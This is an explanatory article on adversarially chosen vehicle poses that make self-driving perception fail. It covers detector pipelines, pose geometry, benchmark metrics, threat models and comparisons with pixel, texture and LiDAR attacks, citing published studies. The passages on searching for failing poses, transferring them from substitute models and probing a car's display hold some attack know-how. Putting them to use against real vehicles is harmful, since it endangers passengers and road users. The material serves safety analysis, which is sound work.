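# Vehicle pose as a threat to self-driving perception, and what it means for safety cases

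## How does a self-driving car work out where other vehicles are?

On December 11, 2023, two driverless Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and the taxis' software wrongly predicted its motion, according to Waymo's own account, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

A self-driving car, called the ego vehicle, has to find every vehicle around it and estimate where each one is and which way it faces. Engineers call the part of the system that does this perception. Most perception software today relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples. A network that recognises a pickup truck in one position may miss the same truck, or put it in the wrong place, once the truck has turned or moved. An attacker could arrange such a position on purpose,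 but it can also occur by chance in ordinary traffic.

### One truck through a modular system

The classic design is a modular pipeline, a chain of programs that each pass their result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists the stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a pickup truck has stopped 40 metres ahead, partly in the self-driving car's lane.

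Cameras record the truck's colour, outline and lights, but they do not measure distance directly. LiDAR does, by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, which produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The points are accurate to a few centimetres but thin out quickly with range. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore in which an object 3 metres away can have 12,000 LiDAR points and one 80 metres away about 100. The cars used to collect the data had six cameras, one LiDAR turning 20 times a second, and five radars, which measure speed directly but locate objects less precisely. Robotaxis have more sensors. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system. Combining the data from these sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

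A 3D detector, usually a neural network, takes the images, the point cloud or both and outputs a list of boxes, one for each object. It represents the truck as a box with a position, size, direction and label.

Tracking links the boxes over time. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the tracking module gives each detected object an identity and estimates its velocity (*Perception Component Design*). *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple tracker. It predicts where each known object should be by assuming constant velocity, pairs the predictions with the new boxes, and corrects each track with a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a prediction with a noisy measurement. Every track has a running score between 0 and 3. A matched box raises the score by the detector's confidence, and a frame without a match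 lowers it by 0.3. A track with the maximum score therefore takes ten missed frames, or one second of the paper's data, to reach zero. This lets the tracker follow an object through a brief gap in detection, but it doesn't help with a truck that the detector never found, because that truck has no track.

Motion prediction comes next. *RetroMotion* (2025), a forecasting model, uses the map and one second of past positions, velocities and boxes to forecast up to eight seconds ahead. For a stopped truck, the correct forecast is that it will stay still. The planner then chooses a path and speed that avoid the forecast positions, here by slowing to a stop behind the truck, and the control software turns that plan into brake pressure.

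Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can lead to a bad plan and a dangerous manoeuvre. If the detector outputs no box for the truck, the object list contains no truck for the planner to brake for. Some systems give the planner a second source of information. Autoware, for example, also sends it the raw LiDAR points from anything the car should avoid, whether or not a detector has identified it, so the planner may still avoid an object that the detector missed.

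### How end-to-end models differ

An end-to-end driving model learns the whole task at once, turning sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Training adjusts every part of the model according to how well the car drives, whereas engineers working on a modular system tune the detector to detect well. Nebot and Berrio Perez say Tesla moved to an end-to-end design in 2024, when a single network running from camera input to vehicle controls replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

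The label "end-to-end" covers very different systems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, show that many influential end-to-end systems still keep structured intermediate results, such as objects or maps of occupied space. Waymo's system is one of them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and proposes a path. Training signals flow back through both, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software says that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar, though Axios adds that the standards Waymo promotes also favour the company because of its head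 start.

When a vehicle is in an unusual position, a single monolithic network and a system with an intermediate object list differ mostly in how visible their errors are. The monolithic network has no explicit list of objects, which Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* gives as a reason why such networks are hard to debug and validate. It may register a turned truck just as badly as a separate detector would, but engineers can see the error only in the path the car takes. With an object list, they can compare the list with what was really on the road.

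### Pose and relative pose

An object's pose is its position and orientation in space, described by six numbers. Three are coordinates, two on the ground and one for height. The other three are angles. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, which sets the direction a vehicle faces. Pitch is how far its nose tips up or down, and roll is how far it tips to one side.

A drone can vary all six pose values, but the road surface largely fixes the height, pitch and roll of a truck on its wheels. That leaves the two ground coordinates and yaw, which a planner needs most because they determine which lane the truck occupies, how far it extends into the next one, and where it would go if it pulled away. Dataset labels reflect this. Sun and colleagues, who released the Waymo Open Dataset, annotated every vehicle with an upright box and a single heading angle, and the nuScenes boxes likewise have yaw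 as their only angle. Neither format can record the pitch of a car whose front wheels are raised on a tow truck's lift.

A detector works from data that sensors gathered from one viewpoint, so what matters to it is the relative pose, the pose of an object as seen from the ego vehicle's sensor. Sun and colleagues define three coordinate frames that make this exact: a global frame fixed to the ground, a vehicle frame that moves with the ego vehicle, and a frame for each sensor. A 4×4 matrix converts positions from one frame to another. Let $T_{obj}$ convert from the truck's own frame to the global frame, $T_{ego}$ from the ego vehicle's frame to the global frame, and $T_{sens}$ from the sensor's frame to the ego vehicle's. The relative pose is then

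$$T_{rel} = T_{sens}^{-1}\, T_{ego}^{-1}\, T_{obj}$$

Changing any of the three matrices changes the result unless another change cancels it out. For example, a truck might be 30 metres straight ahead of the ego vehicle, facing the same way. For simplicity, we can assume the sensor is at the ego vehicle's centre.

- If the truck turns 40° on the spot, its distance stays the same but its relative yaw goes from 0° to 40°, and the sensor now picks up its flank as well as its tail.
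- If the ego vehicle turns 10° to the left, the truck has not moved at all, yet it now lies about 5 metres to the right of the car's forward axis, and its relative yaw has changed by 10°.
- If a knock twists the sensor mount by 2°, the truck shifts by about 1 metre in the sensor's frame. Software that still uses the old mounting angle will place it a metre off.

Moving a LiDAR higher also changes the data, even when the software has the new height, because the laser beams then hit different parts of the truck.

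### What a detector reports and how benchmarks score it

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, write the standard output for one object as

$$B = [x_c, y_c, z_c, l, w, h, \theta, class]$$

The first three numbers give the centre of the box, the next three give its length, width and height, and $\theta$ is its heading, or yaw. The class is a category such as car, truck or pedestrian. The detector also attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the object is there. According to the documentation for Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint*, a LiDAR detector, its "existence probability" field holds the network's classification confidence, not a probability.

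Software keeps the boxes that score above a detection threshold and discards the rest. The tracker that Sun and colleagues built discards any box that scores under 0.2, so a truck that scores 0.19 is missing from the tracks, just as if the network had produced no box for it. A lower threshold detects more real vehicles but also more phantom ones, which can make a car brake unnecessarily.

Two ratios describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that correspond to real objects. If ten vehicles are present and the detector outputs twelve boxes, eight of them correct, recall is 80% and precision 67%. Average precision (AP) summarises the balance over all thresholds. With $p(r)$ as the precision at recall $r$,

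$$AP = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\, dr$$

which is the area under the precision-recall curve after smoothing out its dips. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 on the scale that most benchmarks use.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a correct box. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box $A$ and the true box $B$ divided by their combined volume, or by their combined area when the comparison is from above:

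$$IoU = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Sun and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.7 to match a predicted vehicle box to a real one. Caesar and colleagues instead match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, to separate detection from size and orientation. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that LiDAR data are often too sparse to determine an object's exact extent. The two rules can give opposite results for the same output. The table shows four errors for a truck 5 metres long and 2 metres wide whose predicted size and height are correct.

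| Error in the predicted box | IoU | Match at IoU 0.7? | Match within 2 m of centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m to the side | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 m along the truck's length | 0.54 | No | Yes |
| Right centre, heading off by 90° | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Right centre, heading reversed | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

Depending on the benchmark, a reported fall in recall may therefore mean that a detector stopped detecting a vehicle, or only that it drew the box at the wrong angle. A box that faces the wrong way, as in the last row, still satisfies both rules perfectly. For this reason, Sun and colleagues added a variant of AP that weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading, and nuScenes reports separate errors for position, size, orientation and velocity.

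Even a carefully defined AP is a poor measure of danger. Mao and colleagues object that it penalises a missed vehicle near the car about as much as one far away, although the near one is much more likely to cause a crash. The overall score also hides large differences by distance. An early LiDAR detector that Sun and colleagues tested scored 63.3 for vehicles overall, but 82.3 within 30 metres and 35.7 beyond 50. Averaging can also hide a single bad pose. If a detector misses one vehicle in a thousand because of its pose, recall drops by only a tenth of a percentage point.

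Three tasks are easy to confuse, partly because engineers call two of them "localisation". Detection means reporting that an object is present, with a confidence score above the threshold. Object localisation means estimating where a detected object is, how large it is and which way it faces. Ego localisation means estimating where the ego vehicle is, which the nuScenes cars did to within 10 centimetres by matching LiDAR data against a detailed map. An error in object localisation misplaces one vehicle, while an error in ego localisation shifts every vehicle on the map together. In the second case, the software can measure the gap to a truck correctly but still assign the truck to the wrong lane.

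### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a trained model fail, although a person would find nothing confusing in it. The textbook method starts with a photograph that the model handles correctly, such as one of a truck. An attacker with a copy of the network calculates how its score responds to each pixel, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that harms detection most, and repeats this until the detector no longer reports the truck, though the picture still looks like one. An attacker without a copy can sometimes do the same by querying the model repeatedly and keeping the changes that lower its score. Attacks can also be physical. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, including some that used adversarial stickers and patches, or lasers that add phantom points to LiDAR data. An attacker can also search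 over a vehicle's positions and headings in the same way. A physically possible pose chosen because it makes perception fail is called an adversarial pose. Such poses matter to a car's safety case whether an attacker or ordinary traffic produces them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

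## What does a pose attacker control, and how does that differ from altering pixels?

A pose attacker chooses a vehicle's two ground coordinates and its yaw so that a self-driving car's perception fails. For example, the attacker might park a truck at an odd angle across a lane. The truck keeps its shape and paint, and the car's sensors and software work as usual.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A pose attacker starts from a scene $s$, which includes the road, the other objects, the light and the ego vehicle. The attacker places a vehicle there with pose $\theta$, chosen from the feasible pose set $\Theta(s)$, the poses that the vehicle could take in that scene. A sensor model $R$ turns the scene and the pose into data, such as images or a point cloud. On a real road the physics of light and laser pulses does this, and in a simulation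 a renderer does. The detector $f$ turns the data into boxes, and a loss $L$ compares them with the vehicle's true box $y(\theta)$. The simplest loss is 1 if no reported box matches the true one and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the pose

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta(s)} L\big(f(R(s,\theta)),\, y(\theta)\big)$$

The pose appears twice because the true box moves with the vehicle. If a truck turned by 90° and the label did not, a perfect predicted box would fail the IoU test. *SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore updates the label at every step of its search for difficult poses.

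*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a pose attacker for systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. The attacker can turn the car in front by any angle, or move it away by any distance, within a permitted range. To withstand the attack, the system must detect the car with a confidence above a set threshold, usually 0.8, and its bounding box must reach a set IoU with the true box. The attacker can therefore succeed by making the system either miss the car or get its box wrong.

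The attacker sets only $T_{obj}$, one of the three matrices that determine the relative pose. The ego vehicle's own motion changes $T_{ego}$, so a single parked truck produces a series of relative poses. If the truck stands 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the sensor's line of sight to it swings by about 14° as the distance ahead shrinks from 60 metres to 10. A perception failure that lasts one frame does little harm if the tracker is already following the truck. A capable attacker would therefore look for a parking position that causes failures along most of the approach.

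### Which poses are feasible

Without limits on $\Theta(s)$, the maximisation has silly answers. The attacker could sink the truck into the road, or simply drive it half a kilometre away, where any detector would miss it. A useful feasible pose set needs at least these restrictions:

- The vehicle touches the ground.
- It does not overlap other objects.
- Enough of it is in view, and near enough, that a good detector ought to find it. A truck hidden behind a building is not a perception failure.
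- Somebody could get it there by driving, parking or towing.

The last restriction matters most for moving vehicles. A parked car can face almost any direction if the driver has room to manoeuvre, but a car under its own power mostly travels the way it points. Towing removes this restriction. The pickup in Phoenix moved forwards along the road while facing backwards and at an angle, which it could hardly have done by itself. An attacker can also use towing deliberately. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), the attacker tows a specially shaped object in the victim's lane and keeps the gap within a chosen range. Much of the attack's effect comes from the object's shape rather than its pose, but towing gives the attacker some control over relative pose in moving traffic.

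Results from an unrestricted set of poses are weak evidence about roads. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) took 3D models of 30 familiar objects, most of them vehicles, and varied only the six pose numbers. An image classifier of the time, a network that gives a whole picture one label, mislabeled about 97% of the random poses. But those poses included school buses upside down, tipped on end or almost touching the camera, which a car will rarely encounter.

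The set of poses can also be too narrow. A rule that all wheels must touch the ground excludes a truck lying on its side after a crash, which a self-driving car needs to detect. That pose may be too expensive for an attacker to arrange, but it still belongs in the set for a safety engineer because crashes produce it.

### What the attacker needs to know

Researchers call an attacker who has a copy of the detector "white-box", and one who can only query it, perhaps a limited number of times, "black-box". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists these levels of knowledge and also considers who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the developer trains the model, the developer can train against it. With self-driving cars, the attacker usually moves second, because the software is already on the road when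 the attacker starts looking for a weakness. But developers update the software, and a pose that defeats one version may not defeat the next.

An attacker without access to the target model can search for poses that fool a substitute and hope they also fool the target. Alcorn and colleagues found that 75.5% of the poses their classifier got wrong also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different data. Both networks are old and the test used the same unrestricted poses, so the figure can't be applied to a current robotaxi. The result still makes keeping the weights secret look like a weak defence. Pose attackers may also have a crude kind of query access in the physical world, because some cars display the vehicles they detect on a screen, and anyone with such a car can park a truck in front of it and see what the screen shows.

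### Attackers and bad luck

Traffic also picks poses, but it does not pick them to cause failures. Let $p(\theta)$ be how often ordinary traffic produces each pose. The expected error and the worst-case error, with $L(\theta)$ as shorthand for the loss at pose $\theta$, are

$$R_{avg} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,[L(\theta)] \qquad R_{max} = \max_{\theta \in \Theta(s)} L(\theta)$$

These can be very far apart. Suppose a detector misses 1% of vehicles in ordinary poses and always misses a vehicle in one particular pose, which turns up once in 10,000 encounters. The average miss rate is

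$$0.9999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 0.010099$$

or 1.01% instead of 1%. Recall drops from 99% to 98.99%, which nobody would notice in a benchmark score. An attacker who knows the pose can park a truck that way every time, and then the miss rate for that truck is 100%. The detector is the same in both cases, and the attacker has only changed how often the bad pose occurs.

Random testing is a poor way to find such a pose. A test set of 10,000 encounters has a 37% chance of not containing it. About 30,000 encounters give a 95% chance of at least one example, but the detector will also have missed some 300 vehicles in ordinary poses, so one or a few extra misses would not stand out. A large fleet with a million encounters a day, however, would meet the pose by chance about 100 times a day.

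How exactly the vehicle must be placed also matters. Say that detection fails only within a band of yaw 2° wide, and that a driver who aims for the middle of the band ends up anywhere within 5° either side. The driver will hit the band about one time in five. A realistic attacker therefore maximises the average loss over small placement errors $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[L(\theta + \varepsilon)]$$

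and prefers a wide failing region to a narrow one, even if the failure in the narrow one is more complete. Wide regions are also the ones that traffic is more likely to enter by accident, so to some extent the attacker's best poses and the unlucky driver's will coincide.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places pose attacks on the boundary between adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how well a model performs on inputs unlike its training data. That seems right, because a pose that causes a failure may simply be rare, and calling it adversarial describes how somebody found or used it.

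### How altering pixels differs

Most research on adversarial examples has used a different set of rules. The attacker receives an image $x$ with a correct label $y$ and may add a pixel-level perturbation $\delta$, provided that its size, by some measure, stays below a small limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

When an attacker alters pixels, the label stays fixed because the scene has not changed. The attacker can adjust every colour value in the image, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 268,203 of them. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes the LiDAR version as a separate displacement for every point on the target, which gives 36,000 values for a vehicle with 12,000 points. A pose attacker controls six values, or usually three when the vehicle is on a road.

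A pose attacker controls only a few numbers, which gives much less freedom than altering pixels, and there may be no pose that makes a given detector fail in a given scene. But the attacker can search nearly all the poses. For example, a stretch of road 50 metres long and 10 metres wide, with a candidate position every half metre and a heading every 5°, has 144,000 poses. A detector running at 20 frames a second could process them in two hours. Even a tiny image has too many possible pixel perturbations to search this way. The defender can run the same pose search first.

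The limit $\epsilon$ means little for poses. If a white truck in front of a dark hedge shifts sideways by one pixel in the image, the pixels along its edges flip between dark and white, a change of nearly the full 255 brightness levels. A common limit in pixel research on small photographs is 8 levels. Gilmer and colleagues also note that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but, for most images, large by any of the usual measures. Turning the truck by 40° changes the data far more than that, but the truck is still obviously a truck.

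Pose attackers don't need to hide their changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that no person could detect, and found no compelling example. They describe several looser rules, and a pose attack fits the one they call "non-suspicious input", where the attacker may present anything that looks real to a human observer. Other drivers will see a badly parked truck and steer around it.

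To alter pixels directly, an attacker has to intercept the data between the camera and the network, or approximate the effect with stickers or projected light. A pose attacker never touches the ego vehicle or its data, and one movement of the truck changes what the cameras, LiDAR and radar all record. Huang and colleagues model this by feeding a single parameter to two functions, one that transforms the image and one that transforms the point cloud. Sensor fusion gives less protection if a change affects every sensor at once, but experiments are needed to show whether the sensors all fail at the same pose.

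### Rotated photographs, an intermediate case

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied an attack halfway between the two kinds. The networks they tested are now dated, but the study is still the clearest demonstration of how random and worst-case errors differ. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height, so the attacker had three numbers to choose. They compared one random transformation with the worst of ten random ones and the worst of a grid of 775. The table gives the share of images that standard classifiers still labelled correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

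| Dataset | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 73% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

On MNIST, random rotations and shifts barely reduce the classifier's accuracy, but the worst-case ones reduce it severely. An evaluator who tested only random changes would have reported that the classifier was robust. An attacker with ten random guesses per image could also reduce accuracy sharply on all three datasets, without knowing how the network works internally.

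Gradient search, the usual white-box method, was a weaker attack than random guessing, leaving ImageNet accuracy at 63% after 200 steps, compared with 48% for the worst of ten random tries. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the left-right shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. The angles that fooled a classifier did not form one continuous range, so a network might fail at 10°, work at 15° and fail again at 20°. If vehicle detectors behave similarly, a test at a few round-number headings could miss the ones that cause failures.

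The classifiers failed even when rotation did not cut off any of the picture. The researchers added a black border to keep the whole picture in the frame and retrained the networks on the padded images. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was then 15%, even lower than before.

The most important result for pose is that training networks to resist pixel changes gave them little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks that had been through adversarial training, in which developers generate pixel-level attacks during training and teach the network to resist them. On CIFAR-10, such a network kept 6% accuracy against the worst rotation and shift, compared with 3% for a standard one, and was less accurate on unchanged images. On MNIST it did far worse than the standard network, with 1% accuracy against 26%. When pixel changes were combined with rotations,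 the damage roughly added up. Resistance to small pixel changes and resistance to rotation therefore appear to be separate properties, and a developer who has the first can't claim the second. Mathematical guarantees against small changes have a similar limit. Huang and colleagues say that classical randomised smoothing, which certifies a model against such changes by averaging its output over added noise, cannot handle changes as large as those from turning a car.

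These experiments do not measure pose failures in driving, so their percentages do not apply to vehicle detectors. Rotating a photograph is like tilting the camera and still shows the same side of a truck, whereas a truck that turns on the road reveals a new side. The classifiers also had to name only one object, which is easier than finding it and drawing a box around it. The gap between random and worst-case error probably does apply to detectors, as does the failure of pixel defences, because both come from changes that involve few parameters but alter many pixels.

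### Cases near the boundary

Many physical attacks involve pose without being pose attacks. Someone who paints a misleading pattern on a car can't control the angle from which the next self-driving car will approach, so the pattern has to work from many angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method called expectation over transformation. It searches for a modified texture $x'$ that gives the wrong label $y_t$ a high probability on average over a distribution $T$ of viewing conditions $t$, including rotations, distances and lighting:

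$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))]$$

A second constraint keeps the new texture looking close to the original under those conditions. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with such a texture and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16 and called it a turtle in 2.

A pose attacker chooses the pose of a fixed object, whereas an attacker using expectation over transformation chooses the object's surface and averages over pose. *Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) applied the second method to driving. It optimised the texture of a computer-generated car over random positions and headings on the ground, so that camera-based detectors would miss the vehicles around it. When this car was added to nuScenes images in random poses, the average precision of one such detector, BEVFormer,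 fell from 42 to 24. The attack works because its effect hardly depends on the car's pose, which makes it close to the opposite of a pose attack.

Pose still limits these attacks. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) found this in *AdvMTO* when they altered a simulated traffic cone to hide it from three detectors. They optimised the cone's colours, and for some detectors its shape, then tested it at various distances and headings. For BEVFormer, they optimised the cone at 6.5 metres and at headings of −30°, 0° and +30°. They measured the detector's confidence in a cone near the right spot, with 0.3 as the detection threshold. The unaltered cone scored 0.79 in their main experiment.

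| Altered cone, BEVFormer | Mean confidence |
|---|---|
| 6.5 m, heading 0° | 0.07 |
| 6.5 m, heading +30° | 0.21 |
| 6.5 m, heading +45° | 0.54 |
| 10 m, heading 0° | 0.60 |

The alteration stopped working reliably outside the headings and distances it was made for. Turning an ordinary traffic cone would not normally matter, because it looks nearly the same from every side, but here the heading determines which part of the altered surface faces the camera. Another detector, DeepInteraction, which uses cameras and LiDAR, never scored above 0.05 at any heading tested, so the weakness depends on the combination of cone and detector. Cui and colleagues treat the altered surface as the attack and pose as a condition that determines whether it works.

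*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that combines altered appearance with changing pose. The attacker chooses a fixed camouflage pattern in advance, which makes a camera system misplace the vehicle's bounding box by an amount that depends on the view. As the camouflaged vehicle and the victim's car move, their relative pose changes and so does the error. This makes the camouflaged vehicle seem to cut in, so the victim's car brakes.

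In a related type of attack, the attacker moves something other than the target. *LiDAttack* (2024) describes earlier work on "location-based" attacks, in which someone places ordinary reflective objects at chosen spots to mislead a LiDAR system. The maths is almost the same, except that $\theta$ now describes the placed objects. If the aim is to hide a vehicle whose pose is fixed, its true box no longer depends on $\theta$.

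A spoofed pose does not count as a pose attack, because nothing physical moves. Where cars share perception data, for instance, an attacker can shift the perceived position of a vehicle without touching it, as in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026). Authentication or cross-checking between cars might stop this attack on data, but neither will help against a truck that really is standing at 40° to the lane.

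A shifted camera mount is harder to classify because it also changes the relative pose, but it does so through $T_{sens}$, which affects everything in that camera's view at once. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, simulated the problem on nuScenes by corrupting the numbers that tell the software where each camera sits and which way it points. The images stayed the same, but the software looked for each location in the wrong part of the picture. With five cameras affected, BEVFormer scored 28% on the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and other properties. Li and colleagues report 52% for the base version of BEVFormer on unaltered data. A correction module that Pan and colleagues built into the detector raised the score in the five-camera test to 40%. The car has a chance of noticing a shifted mount by comparing cameras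 or checking against a map, because every object in the view shifts together, which doesn't happen when a single vehicle is in an awkward pose.

### Why would an attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues object to much of this research. Their main example is the stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. If the attacker wants a crash, they say, covering the sign or knocking it down takes less effort and expertise. Neither method needs a neural network, and resistance to small perturbations would not stop either one. More generally, if the attacker has an easier way to reach the goal, the research problem probably leaves out what matters for security.

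The objection applies to pose attacks with some force, since a person who has a truck and wants to hurt a robotaxi's passengers can drive into it. But a pose attack has a few advantages over ramming. The attacker can walk away and later blame bad parking. Human drivers would pass the truck safely, so only cars with the vulnerable software would be at risk. And once an attacker finds a pose that causes a failure, it may work against every car in the fleet until the next update. Those advantages might appeal to an extortionist or a hostile state, but they are speculative, and the case for studying pose shouldn't rest on them.

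Gilmer and colleagues give a better reply in the same paper, which is that stop signs also blow over in the wind, and a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whatever the reason. A finely tuned pixel pattern will almost never arise by chance, so a developer can reasonably give it lower priority if no attacker would use it. But poses do occur without an attacker, as when two cars hit the Phoenix pickup that was travelling backwards across two lanes.

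How often the failure happens by chance depends on the kind of change. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a rooftop object that hid the car beneath it from a LiDAR detector 80% of the time. They noted that this could happen without an attacker, because people carry furniture and sports equipment on their roofs. However, a random object on the roof reduced detection only slightly, so most real cargo is probably harmless and the failure needs a rather special shape. For pose, the likelihood of an accidental failure depends on how much of $\Theta(s)$ fails and how often traffic enters that region. The Gilmer objection is strong if the region is tiny and traffic almost never enters it, but weak if the region includes things like jackknifed trailers and cars on tow trucks.

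Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a stop-sign classifier is worth having if it resists invisible changes but does worse on ordinary signs. The same concern applies to repairs for rare poses. If retraining fixes the 1-in-10,000 pose from the earlier example but raises the miss rate for ordinary poses from 1% to 1.1%, the car avoids one miss in every 10,000 encounters but makes about ten new ones. Without an attacker, that's a bad trade unless the rare miss is much more dangerous than the common ones.

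## Why are familiar vehicles harder to recognise in unusual poses?

The main cause is probably the training data, which comes from recorded drives in which nearly every vehicle follows a lane. Sensor geometry and detector design add to the problem.

### Training data follow the lanes

*Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) grouped the vehicles in part of the Waymo Open Dataset by the angle between their heading and the nearest axis of the ego vehicle, either straight ahead or straight across. This angle is at most 45°. If vehicles faced all directions equally often, each of the three 15° bands would hold a third of them. The scores below are average precision weighted by heading accuracy, out of 100, for two LiDAR detectors.

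| Angle from nearest axis | 0–15° | 15–30° | 30–45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicles | 81.4% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Detector with template boxes | 67.1 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
| Detector that finds centres | 67.8 | 46.4 | 51.6 |

Training adjusts a network to lower its average error over all the examples. With these shares, lowering the error on aligned vehicles by one point reduces the average as much as lowering the error on the most turned vehicles by ten points. A network can therefore finish training with a low average error but still recognise turned vehicles poorly.

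The comparison isn't controlled. Turned vehicles are common at junctions and in car parks, where other cars often block the view, so blocked views could explain some of the drop. The score also combines missed vehicles with badly drawn boxes.

The ego vehicle's own driving adds to the imbalance. When it turns, the relative yaw of everything around it changes, but *Estimation of Kinematic Motion from Dashcam Footage* (2025) found that most of its footage came from cars driving fairly straight.

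Training data contains even fewer views of car roofs. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, report that a pretrained detector's accuracy on an ordinary car fell rapidly once the camera's downward angle exceeded 45°. The detector labelled top views of the car "cell phone". They note that most datasets contain few such views. A self-driving car's cameras seldom view other traffic from above, but they can face the roof of a car lying on its side after a crash.

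### The visible surface changes with yaw

Treat a car as a box of length $L$ and width $W$. From far away, at an angle $\psi$ from directly behind, its apparent width is

$$w(\psi) = L\,|\sin\psi| + W\,|\cos\psi|$$

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide appears 1.8 metres wide from behind, but 3.2 metres wide after a turn of only 20°. The car's side makes up nearly half of that width. The tail lights appear closer together and the wheels on one side come into view, so a network that relies on the usual pattern of a car's rear has less of that pattern to use.

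A sensor's viewing angle on a car also depends on where the car is. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, illustrate this with a car at 45° straight ahead of a camera. If the car moves far enough to one side without turning, the camera faces one end of it directly.

Ordinary traffic supplies some oblique views, but mostly at short range. If a car in the next lane is 3.5 metres to the side and facing the same way as the ego vehicle, the sensor views it from about 19° off its rear when it is 10 metres ahead, but only 5° when it is 40 metres ahead. A distant vehicle usually appears at an oblique angle only if it has turned, so a detector has fewer chances to learn such views at the distances where early braking matters most.

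### More LiDAR points do not ensure detection

Suppose a LiDAR fires a pulse every 0.2° as it turns. At 30 metres, neighbouring pulses land

$$30 \times \tan(0.2°) \approx 0.105 \text{ metres}$$

apart. A 4.5-metre side then returns about 43 points per scan line, and a 1.8-metre rear about 17. The formula for apparent width gives the angles in between.

| Viewing angle from the rear | Points on rear, 30 m | Points on side, 30 m | Total, 30 m | Total, 60 m |
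|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 17 | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| 20° | 16 | 15 | 31 | 15 |
| 60° | 9 | 37 | 46 | 23 |
| 90° | 0 | 43 | 43 | 21 |

The scan lines also spread apart vertically with distance, so doubling the distance leaves about a quarter of the points. Real counts are lower where other objects block the pulses or where glass and dark paint return them weakly.

The template-based detector that Yin and colleagues tested scored about a third lower on the most turned vehicles than on the aligned ones, even though, by the arithmetic above, a turned car should be easier to detect than one seen from behind. A turned car returns more points, and they form an L shape that shows its heading, length and width. Seventeen points in a straight line along a bumper show the width but not the length. The extra points seem not to have made up for the lack of training examples, the poor fit of the templates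 and the obstructed views.

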